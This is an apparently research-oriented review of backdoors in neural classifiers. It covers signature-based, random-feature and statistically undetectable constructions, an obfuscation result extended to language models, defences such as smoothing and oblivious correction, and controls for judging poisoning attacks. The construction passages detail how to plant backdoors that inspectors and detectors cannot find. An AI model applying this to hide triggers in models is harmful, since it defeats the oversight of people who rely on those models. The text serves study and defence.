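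A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing it in use doesn't help anyone else use it. For example, if the bank discovers a hundred altered loan applications along with the originals, these pairs don't help the bank or anyone else alter another application. The formal definition compares a person who has only the model with one who can also ask the key holder to alter inputs of their choice. The second person must be practically no better at finding a new adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues use a comparison because the model may also have ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone might find without help.

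### A signature hidden in the input

The first construction uses digital signatures, which normally prove who wrote a message. The signer has a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. The signer can use the signing key to compute a signature for any message. The signature is a string of bits that anyone can check with the verification key. Nobody without the signing key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many others.

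The attacker adds a signature check to an existing classifier. Divide the bits of an input into three parts: w, which holds most of the input, y, which names an output, and σ, which has room for a signature. The backdoored model then computes

f′(w, y, σ) = the output named by y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and f(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To attack an input, the attacker sets y to the output they want, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. The signing key is the backdoor key. An ordinary input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so clean accuracy does not change.

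The backdoor is black-box undetectable because the original and backdoored models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding a difference would require forging one. Access to the model's code does not make forgery feasible, because the code contains only the verification key. PGD with full access to the weights would therefore fail to find the planted inputs. The backdoor is also non-replicable, because old signatures do not help anyone forge a new one. The proof of undetectability assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

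Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler check that lacks this protection. The attacker divides the input values into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each, which sets whether that group must contain an odd or even number of non-negative values. An input passes the check if every group meets its requirement. A random input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while the attacker can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one value per group. But the secret bits are in the model, so anyone who reads them can use the backdoor. Someone who collected enough altered inputs could also work out the bits.

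The signature construction works on any classifier and needs no training data, but it isn't white-box undetectable, because a person who inspects the network may notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version in which the check is a four-layer neural network, which looks more natural, but they cannot prove that it is undetectable. They leave open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

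Retraining the model is unlikely to remove the signature check. Ordinary inputs never pass it, so in most versions they produce no gradient to change its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make a whole network immune to gradient descent by running three copies and taking a majority vote. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy, which cannot change the vote, so every gradient is zero. A developer who tried to retrain this network would notice that the weights did not change, so the attacker may prefer to protect only the signature check.

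### How much of an image a signature changes

Suppose the signature is 512 bits long and the attacker stores each bit in the lowest bit of a different pixel value. About half of the bits will already be correct by chance, so the attacker changes around 256 values, each by 1 on the 0–255 scale. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the signature occupies about 0.3% of them. In a small CIFAR-10 image, it occupies a sixth of the values. Marksman's triggers, by comparison, can change every value by up to 13.

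The change is invisible, but it stops working if any other bit of the image is altered, because the signature covers the rest of the image. Saving the picture as a JPEG, or printing it and photographing the print, would almost certainly disable the trigger, so the attacker has to deliver the exact file to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the trigger tolerate some noise, provided the noise is much smaller than the change the attacker makes.

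The formal proof covers models with two outputs, where y is a single bit and the attacker chooses either answer. Extending it to many classes looks straightforward. Ten bits can name 1,024 classes, enough for ImageNet's 1,000, and the attacker would sign those ten bits along with the rest of the image. The argument about forgery stays the same. The signature backdoor can therefore let the attacker choose any input and any class, even long after training.

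### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Training leaves these numbers alone and chooses only the output weights wᵢ. The model's answer is the sign of Σ wᵢφᵢ(x), so it is either +1 or −1.

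The attacker picks a secret list of numbers s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then reverses the sign of every cosine. If gᵢ·s is 3.5, for example, and u stands for gᵢ·x + bᵢ, then

cos(2π(u + 3.5)) = cos(2πu + 7π) = −cos(2πu).

When every φᵢ changes sign, their weighted sum also changes sign, and the model gives the opposite answer. The proof assumes that the original sum is not extremely close to zero, because the reversal is slightly inexact.

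Detecting the backdoor requires noticing that the lists gᵢ lie in thin parallel layers, a pattern called Gaussian pancakes. The layers are obvious to anyone who knows s. Without s, finding them is as hard as the continuous learning with errors problem. An efficient solution to that problem would give a fast quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on problems of this kind being hard. A statistical detector such as spectral signatures would therefore have to solve a hard lattice problem to find this backdoor.

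The bank could demand proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data, and the company could truthfully provide it. But the bank would also have to check where the random numbers came from.

However, this backdoor is easy to copy because the attacker always adds the same s. Anyone with one altered input and its original can subtract the original from the altered input to get the key.

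Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The attacker draws the random weights so that they vary slightly more in one secret direction. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the average activation above the model's threshold. Detecting the extra variation is as hard as the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. The attacker changes only a few of the input's values, but the change need not be small. For inputs of length 1, the proof sketch requires a change longer than 1/θ, where θ measures the extra variation and must stay bounded.

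### A flipped answer is less than a free choice

Neither white-box construction lets the attacker choose among many classes. The cosine backdoor reverses the model's answer, and the ReLU backdoor can only turn a "no" into a "yes". A "yes" may be all a loan applicant wants, but Marksman gives the attacker a free choice of class.

Adding classes to the cosine network would not help the attacker much. Suppose the network had ten classes, each with its own output weights, and chose the class with the highest score. Adding s to an image would flip the sign of all ten scores, so the class with the lowest score would win. The attacker could therefore force only one particular wrong class for each image.

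The cosine backdoor may give its owner no advantage over other attackers. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn but do not explain it.

A likely reason is that cosine networks of this kind are already very sensitive to changes in the input. Moving the input a distance of 1 in a random direction shifts each gᵢ·x by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and a shift of 1 is a full turn of the cosine. This scrambles all the features and leaves the answer close to a coin flip. Someone without the key could therefore try random moves of length 1 until the answer changed, and these moves are shorter than the key, which has a length of at least 2.

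This conflicts with Goldwasser and colleagues' claim in the original paper that their backdoors need far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples, which require changes of length about √d for inputs with d values. That comparison describes classifiers in general and apparently doesn't hold for this one. The proof of undetectability is unaffected, but the backdoor is less alarming if similarly small changes can already fool the classifier without the hidden key.

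### Certifying that a model is robust

Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, meaning ones with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in models trained this way, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a robust one, even though the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example next to every input.

A test that certifies the honest model must then certify the backdoored one almost as often. To avoid ever certifying a backdoored model, it would have to reject nearly all honest models too, at least for changes as large as the backdoor needs. So a reliable certificate may be possible, but it would be useless for models trained this way.

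The signature construction works on any model, so no efficient test that uses only inputs and outputs can certify robustness. For tests that also use the weights, the proof covers only the one-layer networks with random features. The proof still holds when the output weights come from a method designed to give certifiably robust linear models, because that method does not check how the attacker drew the random features.

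One defense is to certify the training instead of the finished model. The bank could supply the random numbers, or several independent servers could generate them together, and the company would prove that it had used them. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only when the company provides only computing power. If the bank relies on the company to design the training procedure, there is no agreed procedure to check.

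### Backdoors that unlimited computing power could miss

An attacker who relies on computational undetectability assumes that detectors have limited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a backdoor for deeper networks that depends much less on this assumption. The honest and backdoored networks are statistically close, so even a detector with unlimited computing power and access to every weight can tell them apart only slightly better than by guessing.

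The networks have the form

M(x) = g(Ax),

where x is a list of n whole numbers, such as pixel values, and A is a table of random numbers from a normal distribution that reduces the n values to a smaller number, m. The developer leaves A unchanged during training. The remaining layers, g, can be trained freely, provided they never shrink or stretch the distance between two points by more than certain factors.

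The attacker first draws a random list z in which every entry is +1 or −1, and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

M(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) ≈ g(Ax) = M(x).

The attacker can therefore change any input by z and know that the output will barely move.

A random table of this shape already has lists of +1s and −1s that it maps close to zero, although nobody knows how to find the best ones efficiently. Planting one more therefore hardly makes the table unusual. The method is more likely to produce tables that have many such lists, but Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little between tables.

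The best possible detector has an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If the first layer reduces 10,000 values to 100, the advantage is about 0.1. A statistician would consider this small, but a cryptographer would want something closer to 2⁻¹²⁸. A simple test that adds up the squares of all the numbers in A comes near the best possible advantage. The total tends to be slightly lower when the attacker has forced Az towards zero.

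The statistical closeness does not depend on any unproven assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that lattice problems are hard only to show that people without the key cannot match the key holder. They define the backdoor's strength as the smallest output difference that someone without the key can efficiently achieve, divided by the largest that the key holder achieves. Apart from factors for the network's size and the stretching in later layers, the strength grows like 2 to the power n/m.

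### Distant inputs with the same output

These are invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a large change to the input causes an unusually small change in the output. Every attack described so far that alters the test image relies instead on a small change that has a large effect.

An invariance-based example could still achieve the attacker's goal of f(x′) = c. The attacker would start with an image that the model puts in class c, then alter it until a person would see something else, without changing the model's output. For example, an attacker who wanted the model to classify a truck as a frog could start with an image of a frog and alter it until it looked like a truck to a person.

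The backdoor does not allow this, because the attacker cannot choose what the altered image looks like. The attacker can only add z, which is a random pattern, or a multiple of it. Adding z once changes every pixel by a single grey level, which nobody would see. Adding fifty times as much makes the noise visible, but a person would still call the image a frog, and that would still be the correct output for the model. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger forms of control.

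A stranger with the weights can do something similar, though less precisely. A first layer that reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers ignores at least 528 independent directions. The stranger can change an image along those directions and round the result to whole grey levels. Rounding moves each of the 256 numbers by about 8, whereas an arbitrary change of 50 grey levels per pixel would move it by about 1,400. The key holder can keep the movement much closer to zero, but the stranger's result may be good enough to fool a classifier.

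The extra precision is more clearly useful for proving who trained a model. The trainer publishes z, which a stranger could not have produced, and anyone can check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros.

### The first experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. The network's first layer reduced each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the network still learned something useful despite its restrictions.

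They then added a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered boot much closer to the original than to another boot chosen at random. To keep the pixel values within range, they first had to make the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%.

In a second experiment, they planted a list z in random tables with 100 inputs and tried to find an equally good list without the key. The figures below give the size of Az, where smaller is better for the attacker.

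| Outputs of the first layer | Planted z | Best result without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.09 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 |

The key holder did hundreds of millions of times better than the best of three search algorithms. A fourth algorithm, a standard method for finding short vectors in lattices, can recover z if the attacker makes Az too small. Bogdanov and colleagues tried it on tables with up to 50 inputs and expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger ones.

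But these backdoors are stronger than the theory permits. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, a random table has lists that bring Az down to roughly 2⁻¹⁰ (about a thousandth). A planted value near 10⁻¹⁰ is far too small to occur by chance, so a detector with unlimited time could find it. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, without proof, that efficient detectors would still fail. They report that each row of one backdoored table passed a standard test for normally distributed numbers. This is weak evidence, because the tampering affects how the numbers in a row combine with z and would hardly show in their overall distribution.

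The Fashion-MNIST network has a similar problem. With m = 256 and n = 784, √(m/n) is about 0.57, which is too large to guarantee much, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact statistical distance to future work. The experiments so far show that the backdoor works and that simple searches don't find it, but they don't show that a strong backdoor is statistically undetectable in a network of practical size.

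### Obfuscated networks and language models

All the white-box constructions described so far need a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the 2022 results to a broader class of networks and to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that this work relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that any two of the same size that compute the same function look alike. This scrambling can take a backdoor hidden only from people who query the model and hide it from people who read the weights too.

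Models without a backdoor must also contain obfuscated programs, because otherwise the obfuscation would reveal which models had one. Few developers would deliver an ordinary model in that form, and doing so might attract suspicion. Obfuscation is also currently far too slow for practical use. The result extends undetectability to language models in principle, but not to those in use today.

Two papers from May 2026 describe backdoors in models closer to ordinary image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the first method hides a sparse secret in the weights of pretrained classifiers, and efficient detectors provably cannot find it under an assumption like the one for the ReLU network. The second method plants a backdoor in a classifier's internal representation, and the paper reports that it survived several defences in experiments.

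### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues propose smoothing, which means adding random noise to an input many times and averaging the model's outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the smoothed model f̃ satisfies

|f̃(x) − f̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

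Nearby inputs must therefore get similar outputs, however the attacker built the model. Accuracy can fall as σ grows, and the proof that the loss stays small assumes that the true answer changes gradually as the input changes.

The guarantee is weak for realistic amounts of noise. In the 512-bit example, the altered image lies at most √512, or about 23 grey levels, from the original. Guaranteeing that this alteration changes the output by no more than 0.25 would require a σ of about 350 grey levels, more than the whole range from black to white. In practice, a little noise would scramble the lowest bits and make the signature invalid. But an attacker who knew how much noise to expect could use an error-correcting code and a larger change to the image.

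Smoothing also fails if the attacker has corrupted the whole neighbourhood of an input, because the model then gives every noisy copy the same wrong answer and averaging doesn't correct it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this by running the suspect model on random inputs, never on the input in question, and computing the answer from the results.

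The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10 but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 4, and asks for 7 + 4, which is 1, and 5 − 4, which is also 1. The user then asks for 1 + 1 and gets 2, the right answer modulo 10. Each of the three questions has a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so the result is correct more than half the time. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

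A defender can treat a backdoored model in the same way if the true answers follow a simple enough rule. For a nearly linear rule, the defender draws two random points that lie on a straight line with the input, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer for the input. Each point on its own is a typical random input, so it almost certainly doesn't contain the attacker's signature. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The procedure needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the size of the input.

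The second method produces an entire clean model. It applies to inputs made of +1s and −1s when a few strong patterns nearly determine the true answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength on fresh labelled data. The same patterns can be found in any accurate model, with or without a backdoor, so the attacker has no influence over the result.

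Both methods require the suspect model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can easily check. They also require the defender to know how inputs are distributed and that the true answers follow the kind of rule each method requires. The defender mostly has to rely on prior knowledge for these two conditions, and if that knowledge is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

These conditions exclude the image classifiers in the earlier attacks. Photographs aren't spread evenly through the space of possible pixel values, and whether a picture shows a frog isn't a nearly linear function of its pixels. Even for a linear rule, the basic method can multiply the model's error by 20 times the number of input values. With 784 inputs, an answer within 0.1 would require a model normally accurate to about 0.000006. A better version slows the growth of the error but assumes that noise in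 the true labels is harmless. For polynomial rules, the error grows much faster. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

The defence also guarantees only an answer close to the one a clean model would have given. This is a narrower aim than robustness, because a clean model can also have adversarial examples.

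## Tests that separate a planted backdoor from an ordinary adversarial example

Marksman made the model assign CIFAR-10 images to the attacker's chosen class every time, but this does not prove that the backdoor was responsible. Small perturbations can push an undefended network into a chosen class without any poisoning, and Marksman allows larger changes than robustness tests on CIFAR-10 commonly do. It can change each pixel value by up to 0.05 of the full range (about 13 grey levels), compared with 8 levels (about 0.031) in those tests. To attribute the result to the backdoor, a researcher has to show that the same change would have failed without it.

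### Reaching a chosen class without a backdoor

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still succeed with perturbations of about this size. *GuidedRay* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker submits altered images and sees only the class the model assigns. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations bounded by 0.03, the best version of the attack reached the chosen class for 36.2% of images within 1,000 queries and 91.1% within 5,000. An attacker who runs PGD with the network's weights has more information, so would presumably do at least as well.

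In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) ran targeted PGD on CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of backdoor, aiming for the backdoor's target class. With a bound of 8/255, PGD succeeded 98.2% of the time on networks with a BadNets patch, 97.0% with a blended trigger, 99.1% with WaNet (a slight warp of the image) and 22.3% with the input-aware attack. WaNet's own trigger succeeded only 60.3% of the time in their experiments, so someone with the weights but not the trigger could reach the target class more often than the person who planted the backdoor.

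Abad and colleagues did not report the same test on clean networks, so these figures don't show whether the backdoor made the target class easier to reach. The low result for the input-aware attack is also a reason not to assume that PGD always works. That attack trains the classifier together with a trigger generator, as Marksman does, and training on so many perturbed images may make the classifier less sensitive to new perturbations. A fair comparison for Marksman would therefore need PGD results for both the backdoored classifier and a clean one.

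Doan and colleagues report neither. As their only check, they remark that the success rate fell to zero when they trained the classifier without the backdoor. This result is hard to interpret. Under their objective, the generator would still have been learning to fool that classifier, so it should have produced ordinary adversarial examples. If the generator was not being trained, the result shows only that an untrained generator's patterns don't fool the classifier.

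### What each control rules out

A high success rate can have several causes besides a backdoor, and they need different controls.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same triggered images on a model trained without poison | The trigger fools any network |
| Random noise of the same size | The model fails under any disturbance this large |
| Targeted PGD of the same size, on the poisoned model and a clean one | The attacker could have reached the class as easily without planting anything |
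| A trigger made with the wrong key or another generator | People other than the attacker can use the backdoor |
| Several independent training runs | The result comes from one lucky run |
| A success rate for every pair of source and target class | The average hides classes that the attacker cannot reach |

Testing the triggers on a clean model takes little compute and can rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, that they work without a backdoor. On clean models, Abad and colleagues' four triggers succeeded about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. A model unaffected by the triggers would produce about the same rates if the test included images already in the target class, so the triggers probably had no effect. By contrast, the faint patterns in Yin and colleagues' feature-migrating attack fooled clean networks almost 30% of the time.

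The clean model should have the same architecture and training procedure as the poisoned one. If the attack uses a generator, the researcher has to freeze it before testing it on the clean model, because a generator that keeps training against the clean model will learn to attack that model too.

Random noise is a much weaker control. Networks that fail badly against PGD usually tolerate random noise of the same size, so a trigger that changes the prediction when noise doesn't could still be an ordinary adversarial example. Comparing against noise mainly helps identify triggers that damage the image so much that the model can no longer recognise anything.

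The number of training runs matters because each run produces a different network. If an attack succeeds in a share p of N runs, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 runs and 5 points with 100. Testing 10,000 images on a single network measures that network's success rate precisely, but doesn't measure how much the rate would change if the attacker trained another. Doan and colleagues report narrow 99% confidence intervals for Marksman but don't state whether they include variation between training runs.

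### Success for every pair of classes

With ten classes, there are 90 ordered pairs of a source class and a different target class. If an attack always works for 89 of them but never makes the model classify a cat as a truck, its average success rate is 89/90, or 98.9%. This looks like complete control, even though the attack always fails for one pair.

Success rates for each target class are more informative than the overall average. In the same example, the rate would be 8/9, or 88.9%, for trucks and 100% for every other class. If the attack could not reach trucks from any class, the rate for trucks would be zero, but the overall average would still be 90%.

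Doan and colleagues list a success rate for each target class but not for each pair of source and target classes. This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, because the lowest rate for any target class was 99.9%. Even if all of that class's failures came from one source class, the attack would still succeed about 99% of the time for that pair.

The gap matters more on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and 39,800 pairs. Marksman's average there was also 99.9%, but about 40 pairs could fail completely with that average, and Doan and colleagues do not report rates for individual classes. Such a concentration of failures may be unlikely, but ruling it out requires the success rate for every pair, or at least for the worst pair.

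### Whether a person still sees the source class

The attacker's goal also requires that people still assign the altered image to its source class. A labelling study tests this directly by asking people to name the class of triggered and clean images shown in random order. The researcher compares how often they are correct with and without the trigger, since people also misread some clean images, especially at 32 × 32 pixels. Each participant should see only one version of a picture, because someone who remembers the original can label the altered version from memory.

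A real-or-altered study instead tests whether people can tell that someone has changed the image. If they do no better than guessing, the trigger is well hidden. A stop sign with a Post-it note on it would fail this test but pass a labelling study, because people would notice the note and still recognise the sign. A 7 retouched so skilfully that people took it for an unaltered 1 would do the reverse.

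Doan and colleagues rely on sample images and their own judgement that the altered pictures look the same as the originals. This is plausible for a change of 13 grey levels, but researchers can judge their own images too generously. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated poisoned training images that earlier papers had described as clean-label. One attack had made a cat unrecognisable, and another had covered an airplane in heavy noise.

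Measuring distance takes less effort than asking people, but it doesn't show what class a person sees. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values by large amounts without changing what object people would name. Erasing the bar at the top of a 7 changes few pixels but may turn it into a 1. Abad and colleagues add that for some triggers, such as warps, there may be no obvious distance measure under which the change is small.

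SSIM and LPIPS are two common measures designed to follow human perception more closely. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and a score of 1 means they are identical. LPIPS compares their features in a trained network, and 0 means identical. Abad and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show how much the two measures can conflict.

| Change to the image | LPIPS (0 = identical) | SSIM (1 = identical) |
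|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.018 | 0.942 |
| Blended trigger | 0.019 | 0.495 |
| Abad and colleagues' perturbations, bound of 8/255 | 0.127 | 0.252 |
| The same, bound of 32/255 | 0.127 | 0.219 |

The patch is a white square that anyone would notice, yet it has the best score on both measures because it covers so little of the image. Abad and colleagues call their perturbations consistently stealthy because LPIPS stays below 0.5, the level above which they say people generally notice a change, but the SSIM scores suggest otherwise. Both scores barely changed when the perturbation bound quadrupled, which suggests that something other than the perturbation, perhaps a difference in image processing, accounts for much of the distance.

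### Re-testing the poisoning attacks under one set of rules

Controls of this kind can greatly change the results. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-tested several poisoning attacks, including Poison Frogs and the label-consistent backdoor, because each paper had used its own networks, training methods and perturbation sizes. They first recreated the original set-ups as closely as they could, then ran all the attacks under the same rules.

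Under the rules, no change to a training image could exceed 8/255, and the test image and classes were chosen at random. Training used random crops and flips. In the transfer tests, the network had already learned its features from a different dataset, and the victim trained only its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the tests where the victim trained the network from scratch, the attacker could poison 500 of the 50,000 images. The success rates on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

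| Attack | Original set-up, recreated | Transfer, network known to the attacker | Transfer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (Poison Frogs) | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope (Zhu) | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | – | – | – | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
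| Hidden trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The figures in the first column come from Schwarzschild and colleagues' own runs, not from the original papers. Their figure for feature collision is higher than the roughly 60% that Shafahi and colleagues reported for 50 poisons.

Most of the results for networks trained from scratch are close to what a clean network would produce by accident. A network with 94% accuracy misclassifies 6% of images, and if the errors are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, each class receives about 0.7% of the images. Only gradient matching clearly exceeded this level. In the transfer tests, the victim had only 2,500 training images, so it probably made more ordinary errors, and some of the success rates below 10% may include many of these errors.

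Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed one condition at a time to see what mattered. Switching to the most common training method and adding crops and flips reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of the convex polytope attack from 88% to 19%. Replacing an older network with a ResNet-18 reduced the hidden trigger attack's success rate from 69% to 18%. When they flipped the chosen image from left to right at test time, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to hide a real object, because a camera is unlikely to capture it twice from exactly the same angle.

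Attack success depended heavily on the pair of classes. The Poison Frogs experiments had mostly used frogs and airplanes, and the convex polytope experiments only frogs and ships, so neither could show that an attacker can freely choose the class. The original experiments had 30 and 50 trials, respectively, and reused the same pretrained networks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original set-ups, they ran 100 trials per test and picked one of ten pretrained networks at random for each trial.

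The common rules put some attacks at a greater disadvantage than others. They applied the 8/255 limit to the whole poisoned image, including any patch, so the label-consistent attack had to use a very faint trigger during training. They also included crops and flips, and Turner, Tsipras and Mądry had already found that these make a trigger in one corner nearly useless. The 1.0% therefore shows only that the attack fails under these conditions.

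Some attacks still worked on Tiny ImageNet. The bullseye attack succeeded in every transfer-learning trial against a known network and in 44% of trials where the network was trained from scratch, compared with 32% for gradient matching. Each percentage comes from 25 trials, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Does an adversarial example use the backdoor?

Comparing success rates does not show how a perturbation makes a backdoored model predict the target class. The perturbation may activate the planted mechanism, in which case the attacker has found an alternative trigger, or it may exploit an unrelated weakness. For example, a perturbation could make a network classify a cat as a dog by imitating the features of the dog trigger or those of an ordinary dog.

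Untargeted PGD is a weak test for a planted backdoor. On Abad and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, it rarely moved images to the backdoor's class. With the WaNet backdoor, it moved only 1.03% of images there. Untargeted PGD tends to cross the nearest boundary, and the backdoor's class is not especially near for most images. A defender therefore can't conclude that a model is clean just because the perturbed images don't concentrate in one class.

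Earlier work found that backdoored models classify adversarial examples as the target class disproportionately often. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, suggest that this holds mainly for datasets with few classes. Their results on CIFAR-10 were closer to the earlier finding, but on CIFAR-100 the preference for the target class mostly disappeared. With BadNets and WaNet backdoors, the target class received up to about 5% of perturbed images, compared with 1% if all classes were equally likely, but some classes without a backdoor received similar shares. Abad and colleagues found no such preference even on CIFAR-10, so the number of classes cannot fully explain the difference.

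Targeted PGD does reach the backdoor's class, but possibly by another route. Abad and colleagues therefore guide the search in feature space. They take a set of images, add the original trigger to each, and compute the average change in the network's features. Scaled to length 1, this gives a backdoor direction d. The search then looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

−J(x′, c) + β · (φ(x′) · d), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

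where J is the loss for the target class c and φ(x′) is the image's position in feature space. The first part is ordinary targeted PGD. The second rewards features that point in the backdoor direction, and β sets its weight.

The guidance did not make the attack more successful. Abad and colleagues tested four backdoors on three datasets, using a ResNet-18 and a bound of 32/255, and ordinary targeted PGD did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 combinations. On Tiny ImageNet with a BadNets patch, for example, PGD succeeded 93.2% of the time and the guided search 89.5%. The guidance is meant to provide evidence about whether the attack uses the backdoor. The guided perturbations aligned better with the backdoor direction, though Abad and colleagues also describe the alignment of ordinary PGD as similar and conclude that both methods reach the same region.

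This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the backdoor direction also leads towards the target class. Any perturbation that makes the network output that class is likely to move the features partly in that direction, with or without a backdoor. At one point Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as every position in feature space that the last layer assigns to the target class, which includes ordinary photographs of that class. It would be useful to measure how well the perturbations also align with the direction from other images towards clean images of the target class. If they aligned much better with the backdoor direction, the case that they use the planted backdoor would be stronger.

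The same problem affects Abad and colleagues' conclusion about defences. After they repaired CIFAR-10 networks with two methods, including neural attention distillation, the original triggers succeeded only 8% to 21% of the time, but the guided search still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time. They infer that the backdoor is still there. But *GuidedRay* reports 91.1% at a similar bound on a network with no backdoor, so the guided search might have done just as well if the repair had been complete. Running the search on clean networks would settle the matter. Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, argue more generally that success rate is too narrow a measure, since a low rate does not show that a backdoor is absent.

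Karayalçin and colleagues tested the role of the backdoor direction by altering the weights of 33 vision transformers so that the networks could no longer write to it. The triggers' average success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. This is much better evidence that the direction carries the backdoor, because it measures the effect of removing the direction.

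With WaNet and another faint trigger that covers the whole image, adversarial perturbations that reached the target class aligned with the backdoor direction in the network's middle layers, but with a BadNets patch they did not. Karayalçin and colleagues argue that this is because PGD can approximately reproduce a faint trigger within its bound but not a bright patch. They also ran PGD on images that already carried a trigger, and on CIFAR-100 about 20% to 50% of these returned to their original class. In these cases the perturbation pushed the features against the backdoor direction, which suggests that it was cancelling the trigger.

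Both methods of finding the direction are useful for studying a known backdoor, but they require the original trigger, which an outsider or defender would not normally have.

### Outsiders who build their own trigger

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, showed that an outsider can exploit a patch backdoor with only the model and some test images. They modified the classifier to resist small adversarial perturbations, then computed large ones against it, because perturbations made this way look more meaningful to people. On poisoned models, these perturbations often contained blotches of colour related to the trigger. A person then picked out a suspicious region and turned it into a new patch.

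On classifiers with five ImageNet classes, the best substitutes beat the original triggers.

| Backdoor | Original trigger | Outsider's substitute | Random patch from the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.6% | 89.2% | 11.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 74.6% | 82.3% | 14.3% |
| Label-consistent | 59.0% | 67.9% | 18.0% |

A patch can also fool a network that has no backdoor, so Sun and colleagues tested clean classifiers. In a user study, five people with basic knowledge of machine learning built patches with this method. The patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones, so nearly all of their effect depended on the poisoning. The same group correctly identified 89% of classifiers as poisoned or clean, compared with 52% for a group that used a standard method that highlights important pixels.

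Sun and colleagues' results are stronger evidence than Abad and colleagues' that outsiders can use the backdoor itself. Sun and colleagues ran the clean-model control, and each of their patches works on many images, whereas Abad and colleagues compute a new perturbation for every image. But Sun and colleagues' evidence is narrower in scope because they studied only patches. They acknowledge that their method does not apply directly to blended triggers or warps, and they did not try it on a trigger that changes from image to image.

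### What a planted backdoor adds

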